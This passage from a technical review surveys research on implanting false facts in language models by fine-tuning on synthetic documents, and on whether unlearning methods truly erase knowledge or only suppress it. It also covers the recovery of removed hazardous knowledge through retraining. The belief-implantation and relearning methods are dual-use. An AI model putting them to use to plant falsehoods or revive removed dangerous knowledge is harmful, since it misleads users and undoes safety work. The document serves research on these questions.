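Another way to change a fact is to train the model on many texts that assume the new version is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

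For each fact, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on them with low-rank adapters. They then tested belief depth, their term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. Some tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it, for example by writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Others challenged the fact directly, including a four-turn debate in which a second model argued against it.

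AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting did well on the indirect tasks, but the model tended to abandon the false fact when challenged. Models trained on documents usually applied the fact in both kinds of test and defended it in debate. Asking a reasoning model to think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

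The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it can only link a subject to a short answer. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant stories several paragraphs long, so they had to split each story into single statements. But giving AlphaEdit many more versions of each statement did not consistently improve its results.

Training on documents also had limits. Models usually began to accept the false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. They did not consistently accept claims that contradict basic science. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

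Slocum and colleagues also examined the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, and tested them on facts left out of the training. The classifiers detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. As with the penguin and the cardinal, new information blended in best when it fitted what the network had already learned.

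*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same depth without separate training for each fact. It trained a model on documents that matched facts given in the prompt, so that it would learn to accept any facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned those facts under repeated objections more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

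### Many weights or many contexts

The document-trained models saw far more text than AlphaEdit used, and that text used the fact in many different ways. Either difference could explain why their knowledge is sturdier, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading knowledge over many weights makes it so.

Slocum and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the variety of the text matters a lot. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as the others, but were much worse at using the fact indirectly. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that models reasoned better with facts about invented capitals after training on indirect passages than after training on direct statements.

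The weight change can be low-rank. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64. Rank-one adapters did much worse after one pass over the documents, but implanted the facts strongly after ten. A rank-one adapter changes each matrix by the same rank as a ROME edit, but adapters usually change many matrices and ROME changes one. A cleaner test would train on the same documents but allow changes only in the layers that AlphaEdit edits.

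A model may also keep a fact under questioning but lose it during further training. Slocum and colleagues tested whether arguments could dislodge a fact, not whether later fine-tuning could. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, facts taught with varied examples survived later training no better than facts taught by repetition.

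## Do unlearning methods erase knowledge or only suppress it?

An edit can change a model's answer while the original answer stays in the weights, and most unlearning methods also seem to leave the targeted knowledge there. When researchers briefly retrain an unlearned model, much of the missing knowledge usually returns, even if the retraining data don't contain it. It is less clear why this happens or whether a more careful method could prevent it.

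### What the methods train a model to do

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and if it runs for long enough, it ruins the rest of the model too. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by training on the retain set at the same time:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set)

A larger α protects other knowledge more. But the first term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the total by making the model's answers to the forgotten questions ever more wrong. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits this by pushing less as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than in the original model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, is still effective and can handle larger forget sets.

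Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model's activations rather than its answers. The model learns to produce scrambled activations in a few layers when it reads text like the forget set, and to keep its normal activations for other text. Later layers then receive little usable information from text like the forget set. McKinney and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU wrote gibberish on a narrow range of topics, such as viruses and hacking.

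All these objectives specify a model's behavior rather than the contents of its weights. A model can make "Tokyo" unlikely by losing the link between John Doe and Tokyo, or by keeping the link and learning something that cancels it out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

### Retraining on some facts to test for others

Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of a thousand invented people. A researcher retrains it on 800 of them and asks it about the other 200. The years are random, so the 800 contain no information about the 200. If the model now gets the 200 right, the answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

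Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based their test on this reasoning. They first define what complete removal would mean. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the answer from the weights. Suppose a model had learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which year the model had learned. Computing mutual information isn't feasible for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy after retraining as a substitute.

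Earlier tests usually measured how fast a model relearned the forgotten facts. But nobody knows how fast relearning must be to show that the facts were still stored, and the retraining itself teaches the model the answers. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others avoids both problems.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with four sets of questions. Three covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, which they filtered to remove overlapping questions. The fourth asked for the birth years of invented people, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method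 should remove the fact itself, not just the model's ability to recall it in one format.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and allowed each method to lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, but this includes some lucky guesses. If the original model gets 65% of questions right, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model gets 57% after retraining. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the retrained model is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery on the historical events. Accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was so strong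 that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

The invented birth years were an exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods left little sign of remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which would fit Chew and colleagues' later finding that fine-tuned knowledge was easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. But the exception may depend on the settings. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), gradient difference lowered accuracy on the same kind of birth years only to 65%, and retraining raised it to 80%.

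A low score after retraining is weaker evidence that knowledge was erased than a high score is that it remained. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, recovering some of them might not recover the rest. To check whether their test could detect this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by training only the upper half. The retain set was other people's birth years, so unlearning had to hide particular people's years rather than birth years in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned years and stayed at 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned years back to 83%.

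The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. After searching through many retraining settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Why forgotten facts return together

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, showed that retraining a network on some of its old memories can also help recover others. They taught a small network 100 random associations, each linking one string of ten zeros and ones to another. They then trained it on five new associations, which interfered with the old ones. When they retrained the network on 50 of the old associations, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The effect appeared even when they retrained it on only ten.

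Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting blurred photographs. If a camera was out of focus, comparing one blurred picture with a sharp picture of the same scene shows how to correct all the other pictures. In the network, the new learning is like the blur. Each association depends on many weights, most of which also serve other associations, so the same weight changes damage them all.

The argument is easiest to follow in a network with one output and no hidden layer. Let g be the error that later learning has added to the weights. For an old input a, the output is then wrong by a · g, and a small step of retraining on a changes the weights by −η(a · g)a. This changes the squared error for another old input b, ½(b · g)², by about

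−η (a · g)(b · g)(a · b)

If g is random, with variance σ² for each weight, the average change is

−η σ² (a · b)²

The square can't be negative, so retraining on one association reduces the error on another on average, unless their inputs don't overlap at all. For random strings of zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculated that an association gets about a quarter of the benefit it would get from direct retraining. With 50 associations in the retraining, these quarters add up. Each of the other 50 gets 50 of them, while each retrained one gets its own full benefit plus 49 quarters:

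(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

For retraining on ten associations, the same calculation gives 0.77. These figures apply only to the start of retraining, and the effect shrinks as retraining continues.

Retraining reduces the noise in a network's weights, so even a network whose weights were almost entirely noise would improve a little on associations outside the retraining data. This improvement is therefore not enough to prove that old knowledge survived. Researchers also need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge.

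Although unlearning doesn't add random noise, it acts on every fact in the forget set in the same way. Much of the weight change may therefore be shared across those facts, like the shift that hid old facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

### What unlearning changes inside a model

Relearning tests can show that knowledge has survived unlearning, but not what was suppressing it. In 2024, Yihuai Hong and colleagues looked for the stored knowledge directly by examining what they call concept vectors, individual value vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote words connected with one concept. Common unlearning methods left these vectors almost unchanged, even though the models talked less about the concepts. Damaging the vectors removed more of the knowledge than those methods did.

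Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found signs of what does the hiding. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning each single number in a layer's vector, contributes to an answer:

influence = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

A neuron has a positive influence on an answer if it makes the answer more likely, and a negative influence if it makes it less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences. But after Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities, negative influences had usually grown much more than positive ones had shrunk. The neurons that supported the answer were still there, but unlearning had made other neurons counteract them.

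They then retrained Llama 3.2 3B on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on others that it had got wrong after unlearning. The retrained model answered 68% of these correctly after unlearning with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 48% with gradient difference and 18% with NPO. Training on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities brought back 14% to 33%. The lower figures are hard to interpret because a model that guesses will answer some of these questions correctly by luck.

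If these hiding neurons are the problem, preventing them should make removal last longer. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative influences from changing during unlearning. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions, the model answered 15% of the others correctly, compared with 48% without the penalty. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the penalty reduced the figure from 28% to 5%, but it helped less when retraining used three-tenths of the questions. Influence is only an estimate based on small changes, so the penalty's success is better evidence than the influence measurements alone.

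Guo and colleagues argue that the same weakness arises because unlearning mostly changes a small subset of layers, which they call cover layers. Once these layers block the answer, the gradients stop removing knowledge from the other layers.

Their remedy starts with ordinary unlearning. They then take a block of neighboring layers from the unlearned model and put it back into the original model, where nothing has learned to block the answer. They freeze all the other layers and apply gradient difference again, so only the block can change. Finally, they return the block to the unlearned model and repeat the procedure with other blocks. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy changed as follows:

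| Questions | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on other forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical events | Gradient difference | 63% | 26% | 68% |
| Historical events | Block re-insertion | 63% | 26% | 36% |
| Hazardous knowledge | Gradient difference | 66% | 31% | 62% |
| Hazardous knowledge | Block re-insertion | 66% | 29% | 39% |

After retraining, the model unlearned with gradient difference was more accurate on historical events than the original, presumably because retraining also gave it practice with the question format. In another model, Zephyr 7B, block re-insertion held up very well on historical events but was no better than gradient difference on birth years. Block re-insertion also involves extra rounds of unlearning, which could explain some of the improvement.

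Guo and colleagues choose the blocks by looking for large gradients on the forget set. The gradients rose sharply in the last two layers, but the researchers excluded those layers because they think the rise comes from producing the output, not from stored knowledge. So even in their method, gradient size is only a rough guide to where the knowledge is.

### Does removal last if it does no other damage?

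Most of these results come from methods that also damaged other abilities a little. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think this damage explains why the knowledge comes back. They ran unlearning 50 times and recorded the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They continued each run, then retrained the model on other facts of the same kind. Accuracy recovered at most to its level at the 0.1% mark, so what the model had lost before then did not return.

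They explain this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by weakening its link to France, but also by weakening what the model knows about capitals in general. In one of their examples, unlearning this sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on facts about other capitals would restore the general knowledge, which would make "Paris" more likely again. By this account, Deeb and Roger saw so much knowledge return because they allowed accuracy on the retain set to fall by up to 5%.

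Experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, partly support this. They used models with one billion weights that had learned and then unlearned facts about fictitious authors. The score measures how much of the forgotten text it is still possible to extract:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on retained data | After retraining on retained and forgotten data |
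|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The top row shows that the retraining taught the model almost nothing about the forgotten authors. Gradient ascent had also reduced a score for the model's other abilities to 0.20, and retraining on retained data raised it to 0.60, the same as in the model that never learned the facts. The damaged abilities and the forgotten facts recovered together, as Sondej and Yang would expect. But the amount of damage doesn't predict how much forgotten text returns, since RMU had left the score for other abilities at 0.56 and its forgotten text came back most.

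RMU's damage may have been concentrated close to the forgotten material. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its weights, estimated from squared gradients. When they used RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, this sensitivity changed by 7.1% for the hazardous texts, 6.0% for harmless texts from the same fields and only 0.2% for general text, so a test on general text would miss most of the side effects. Across 12 methods, they found that similar amounts of forgetting could come with very different internal changes. They also note that such changes don't prove the knowledge is gone.

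To avoid damaging general knowledge, Sondej and Yang remove the general part of each weight change before applying it. A weight change is the product of the activations going into a layer and the gradients coming back to it. Many texts share the same main directions in both. For the activations, the method first removes the component along their average, which leaves a′, and then calculates

a_specific = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

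where the pᵢ are the directions in which activations vary most from text to text. It removes 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and changes only feed-forward layers. AlphaEdit protects old facts in a similar way.

The training objective also affects whether knowledge is erased or only suppressed. When Sondej and Yang trained a model only to make the harmful answer less likely, it stopped recalling the answer but could still recognize it in multiple-choice questions. Training it to disrupt what the feed-forward layers add to the running sum of layer outputs prevented both recall and recognition.

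In Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and Yang's method lowered accuracy on hazardous questions, measured after retraining, by over 30 times as much as the best alternative they tested, while raising the loss on general text by a thirtieth as much. The first ratio is so large partly because the alternative had hardly any lasting effect. Stopping other methods early doesn't help. When Sondej and Yang held them to the same 0.1% limit, none lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, even before retraining.

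Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest level at which the pattern in their 50 runs held. Other models or forget sets may have a different threshold or none at all.

### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, McKinney and colleagues tested a method that also tries to leave other abilities alone. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η G⁻¹ ∇L_forget

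where the gradient ∇L_forget points toward a larger error on the forget set, and G measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the model's outputs on the retain set. G⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that matter for those outputs, much as C⁻¹ does in ROME. K-FADE reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 30%, about as far as RMU and a third method called ELM. It changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions about 40% less than RMU did.

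Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all of the accuracy on the biology questions, whichever of the three unlearning methods had been used. Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to do this in the models unlearned with RMU and ELM. Models unlearned with K-FADE recovered less when trained on Wikipedia text, but training on harmless biology papers restored their accuracy.

This counts against the hope that causing less damage is enough, but it doesn't refute Sondej and Yang. K-FADE still lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test by about one percentage point, so it may well have passed the point at which they expect removal to become reversible. McKinney and colleagues also found a partial remedy for companies that keep control of their models. The company can save the weight change from unlearning and add it again after each round of fine-tuning:

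new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This suppressed the knowledge again, most effectively with K-FADE, even after training on part of the forget set. It offers no protection once other people have the weights.

Other work from 2026 also found that forgetting was incomplete. *Erased, but Not Gone* looked for traces without training the unlearned model further, by comparing the changes from unlearning with those from retraining without the forget set. With one method, SCRUB, the two pointed in nearly the same direction on the forget set (cosine similarity 0.93) but in partly opposite directions on the retain set (−0.28). For a second retrained model, the figures were 0.96 and 0.54. Even on the forget set, the unlearned models' internal representations were clearly less like those of a retrained model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions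 combining several facts were often easier to recover than direct ones. It suggests that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves many connections around it intact.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives another possible explanation for why harmless training revives forgotten material. It attributes the effect to syntax, so the form of the sentences in the new data may matter as well as their subject.

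*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports more success. Knowledge removed with its method, JensUn++, did not resurface after further training on data that excluded the forgotten facts. But this is a milder test than retraining on some of those facts, which usually brought back more answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

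## Does aiming at the right weights make removal last?

Most unlearning methods can change any weight in the model, so training can hide a fact instead of removing it. Deeb and Roger hid facts on purpose by unlearning only in layers that did not hold them. Localized unlearning aims to prevent this by finding the weights that hold the knowledge and changing only those.

A localized method first chooses a mask, which is 1 for every weight it may change and 0 for all others. It then applies an ordinary unlearning step through the mask:

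new weights = old weights + mask × unlearning step

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the mask. SalUn, designed for image models, selects the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. MemFlex selects the parts of a language model where the gradients for the forget set and the retain set diverge. Engineers can also use AlphaEdit for unlearning, which changes only one matrix in each of a few layers.

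Changing fewer weights might do less damage, but it is harder to tell whether it makes the removal last longer. Methods for finding knowledge are unreliable, so when localized unlearning fails, it could mean either that the method identified the wrong weights or that the choice of weights doesn't matter much.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

The best case for choosing carefully which weights to change comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). It starts from Geva and colleagues' account, in which feed-forward layers look up a subject's properties and later components extract the one needed. Guo and colleagues suspected that causal tracing and similar methods favor the later components, because these methods score a component by its effect on the model's output. Changing the later components could block one way of retrieving a fact but leave other ways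 intact, for example when the question has a different format.

Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers that do the lookup. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They selected the feed-forward layers in each model's range.

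CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the feed-forward layers that supply those components with information.

They fine-tuned only the selected weights, with a loss that also rewarded the models for keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. In one test, the models had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport, and their scores on the MMLU knowledge test:

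| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching. It appeared to work perfectly when tested only with the original prompt, but the models still chose the right sport in most multiple-choice questions.

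Guo and colleagues also tested replacing facts instead of removing them. They assigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, and gave false answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact statements. Every selection did well on the training prompts. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, with accuracy on the new answers more than 40% higher than with the other selections. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions, and usually on rephrased statements.

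They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits to weights chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The other tasks were uninformative. A model retrained on half the basketball players can simply answer "basketball" for the rest. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the original knowledge returned, whichever weights they had edited.

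The relearning result gives only limited support for targeting particular weights. Training the lookup layers did only somewhat better than untargeted training, and Guo and colleagues describe training all the weights, all the feed-forward layers or a random selection as competitive with training the lookup layers on this test. Training the weights that causal tracing picked did clearly worse than untargeted training.

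The researchers also tuned the learning rate for only three selections and reused those rates for the others, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. As further evidence, they report that classifiers could read the original sport from the early layers less often after edits to the lookup layers. But they had chosen the lookup layers with the same kind of classifier, so this drop is not surprising.

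### Resetting weights instead of training them

An engineer can also reset the selected weights to fresh starting values, which destroys whatever they held, and then retrain them on the retain set. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, developed a method of this kind for image classifiers, called Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). It gives each weight θⱼ a score

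sⱼ = |θⱼ · gⱼ|

where gⱼ is the weight's gradient on the forget set. A weight scores highly if it is large and small changes to it would strongly affect the network's error on those images. DEL averages the highest scores within each channel, a group of weights that detects one feature, and resets the top channels until it reaches a limit, such as 30% of all weights.

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested this on a network that had to forget 10% of its training images, all from two of the ten classes. After DEL, its accuracy on those images was within half a percentage point of a network retrained from scratch without them. Its accuracy on new images was about two points lower than the retrained network's.

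To check whether it mattered which weights they reset, they compared three ways of choosing channels or weights with random choices that had the same number in every layer. With 16% of the weights reset, the networks remained more accurate on the images to forget than the retrained network, by these margins:

| Method of choosing | Chosen weights | Random weights in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
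| DEL | 2.9 points | 8.6 points |
| SalUn's gradients | 8.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Channels critical to single images | 13.3 points | 18.6 points |

The chosen weights came about five points closer to the goal each time, but they also lowered accuracy on new images by up to 1.6 points more. This is good evidence that the choice of weights can matter within a layer as well as between layers.

DEL's advantage over choosing channels with large weights depended on which images were to be forgotten. When the images came from all ten classes, DEL ended up 0.7 points from the retrained network, compared with 1.3 points for choosing by weight size. When they came from only two classes, the differences were 1.6 and 6.0 points. This may be because few weights are specific to a forget set that resembles the rest of the training data.

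Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also tried resetting whole layers. Resetting a few of the layers closest to the output left the network too accurate on the images it was meant to forget. Resetting layers close to the input effectively lowered that accuracy, but often harmed accuracy on new images too. This doesn't show that the early layers held the memories, because every later layer depends on their output.

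All these scores measure what the classifiers output after removal, and networks with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds. Resetting has an advantage over ordinary unlearning because the selected weights can't keep the old knowledge while learning to cancel it out, but copies in other weights can survive either method.

### Subtracting a memory

*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating a memory's share of each weight matrix and subtracting it. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory in the brain an engram. The proposed counterpart in a network is a matrix W⁺ that teaches the material when added to the weights from before training, and removes it when subtracted from the trained weights.

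Suppose training has changed a layer's weights by ΔW. Let the columns of X⁺ be the layer's inputs for the material to remove, and those of X⁻ its inputs for everything else. W⁺ should act like ΔW on X⁺ and do nothing to X⁻, so Kwon and colleagues minimize

‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W⁺ = ΔW Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹, with Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ

The formula divides the weight change along each input direction according to how much of the activity there comes from each set of data. If three quarters of the activity along a direction comes from the material to remove, then W⁺ contains three quarters of the change along it. The more two memories overlap, the more subtracting one damages the other. In an image classifier with 100 classes, removing a class such as maple trees lowered accuracy on closely related classes by an average of 0.8 percentage points and had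 almost no effect on unrelated ones.

Kwon and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, the subtraction equals a single step of natural gradient descent. Like K-FADE, natural gradient descent adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each direction affects the model's outputs. But the step moves the layer toward giving no response to the target inputs, which differs from how it responded before learning them.

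In practice, the method also replaces ΔW with the whole weight matrix W, assuming that the random starting weights contain nothing useful. That is reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch. But if a language model learned the material in fine-tuning, its earlier weights already held most of what it knows. W⁺ then includes some of that earlier knowledge, so the subtraction doesn't simply reverse the learning.

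The method took about two minutes on facts about fictitious authors in Llama 3.2 1B and removed memorized text very effectively. Its combined score for forgetting, general ability and privacy was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for SimNPO. Its privacy score, which measures how hard it is to tell that the model was trained on the removed text, was particularly low.

The traces were largest in the query and key matrices in attention and the gate matrices in the feed-forward layers. Editing only these gave the same combined score as editing all the matrices, while editing only the others reduced it to 0.24. But the method subtracts a smaller share of W⁺ where the trace is relatively small, so the other matrices were already receiving weaker edits. The test is therefore better evidence about which edits make the method work than about where the facts are stored.

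### Why other weights can work just as well

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, make the strongest case against targeting specific weights. They first tested MemFlex and two other methods for selecting value vectors in the feed-forward layers. Unlearning worked slightly better with a random 10% of the vectors than with the 10% selected by any of these methods. Because the methods might have picked out the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues then built models in which they knew where the facts were stored.

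They fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on nine-tenths of a set of facts about fictitious authors. They then taught each model the remaining facts by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they unlearned those remaining facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Unlearning usually involves a trade-off, so a comparison at a single moment can favor whichever method happens to have gone further. Lee and colleagues instead measured how much of the unwanted and the wanted text it was possible to extract throughout unlearning, and combined the results into one score, where higher is better. The averages over five runs were:

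| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, storage site | Llama 3.1 8B, other vectors | OLMo 2 7B, storage site | OLMo 2 7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

DPO, like NPO, treats the unwanted answers as examples of what not to say. None of the differences was statistically significant, and they favored the storage site about as often as the other vectors.

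Perhaps knowing where the unwanted facts were stored didn't help because the objectives specified only the final output. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model to match the output of every feed-forward layer in the model that had never learned them. Even then, the other vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the vectors that had changed. They conclude that unlearning doesn't require changing any particular set of weights.

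The reason is that a feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of many value vectors. Suppose that John Doe's name activates two of them, with strengths m₁ and m₂, and that they add v₁ and v₂ to the score for Tokyo. The total is

score = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂

Fine-tuning has raised v₁ from 0 to 2 and left v₂ at 0. If the name activates both vectors with strength 1, the score is 2. An engineer can lower the score to 0 by returning v₁ to 0, or by leaving v₁ alone and lowering v₂ to −2. A real layer has thousands of value vectors, so a great many combinations of changes would give the same score.

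For this prompt, the two solutions work equally well. But suppose another wording activates the first vector with strength 1 and the second with only 0.5. The score is still 0 if the engineer reset v₁, but it is 1 if the engineer lowered v₂. Later fine-tuning that moves v₂ back toward 0 would expose the fact in the same way. Changing other weights can therefore do as well on the scores Lee and colleagues used, yet only suppress the fact.

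Lee and colleagues' result is also compatible with Guo and colleagues'. They drew both sets of vectors at random from the whole model, so both sets included vectors from the layers that look up facts. Which stage of processing an engineer changes could therefore matter, even if the choice of vectors within that stage does not.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of the experiment. It covers only feed-forward layers, and they put the facts into a tenth of the value vectors and froze everything else, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights.

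### LACUNA, a model with a known storage site

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also built models with a known storage site, and then tried to recover the removed information. They used two OLMo models, of one and seven billion weights, and wrote the information into them from 1,200 synthetic profiles of people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the individual weights outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers.

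The models then trained on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about these people, and questions with answers. Ordinary text could change every weight. When a text or question concerned someone in one of the groups, the training procedure set the gradients to zero outside that group's mask, so the model could store the information only in the weights inside the mask.

The models memorized fewer details than models trained without masks, but enough for the experiment. With masks of 1% or 2%, they memorized too little to be usable. Masked training changed scores on general tests only slightly.

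Three groups supplied the people to forget and the other three the people to retain, with 100 profiles on each side for each kind of detail. Boglioni and colleagues then tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, along with OracleGrad, which is given the location of the knowledge to remove. OracleGrad is ordinary gradient difference, but it may change only the weights assigned to the three groups to forget.

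They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from inside the right masks gets a higher score than one from outside. The score reflects how much unlearning changed a weight, or how far it reversed the change from when the model learned the profiles. A precision of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favorable one for each method. For email addresses, the results were:

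| Method | Precision, 1B model | Forgotten text still right, 1B model | Forgotten text still right, 7B model | Change in MMLU, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

Precision was almost the same for phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers, and in the larger model. SimNPO never scored above 0.516, and OracleGrad never scored below 0.910. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only certain parts of the network, but their precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it only in those parts.

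OracleGrad's precision was high by design, since it could change only the right weights. But a method did not need to be precise to make the models stop giving the answers. In the larger model, MemFlex suppressed email addresses as completely as OracleGrad did, though MemFlex's precision was no better than chance. This supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that many different sets of weights can produce the same forgetting.

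Knowing where the details were stored did seem to limit the side effects. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. But details about the people to retain were stored in different weights from details about the people to forget, which protected them from OracleGrad by design. The retain set also contained nobody from the groups to forget, so this test would not have detected whether OracleGrad erased everything else the model knew about people in those groups.

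### Did the removal last?

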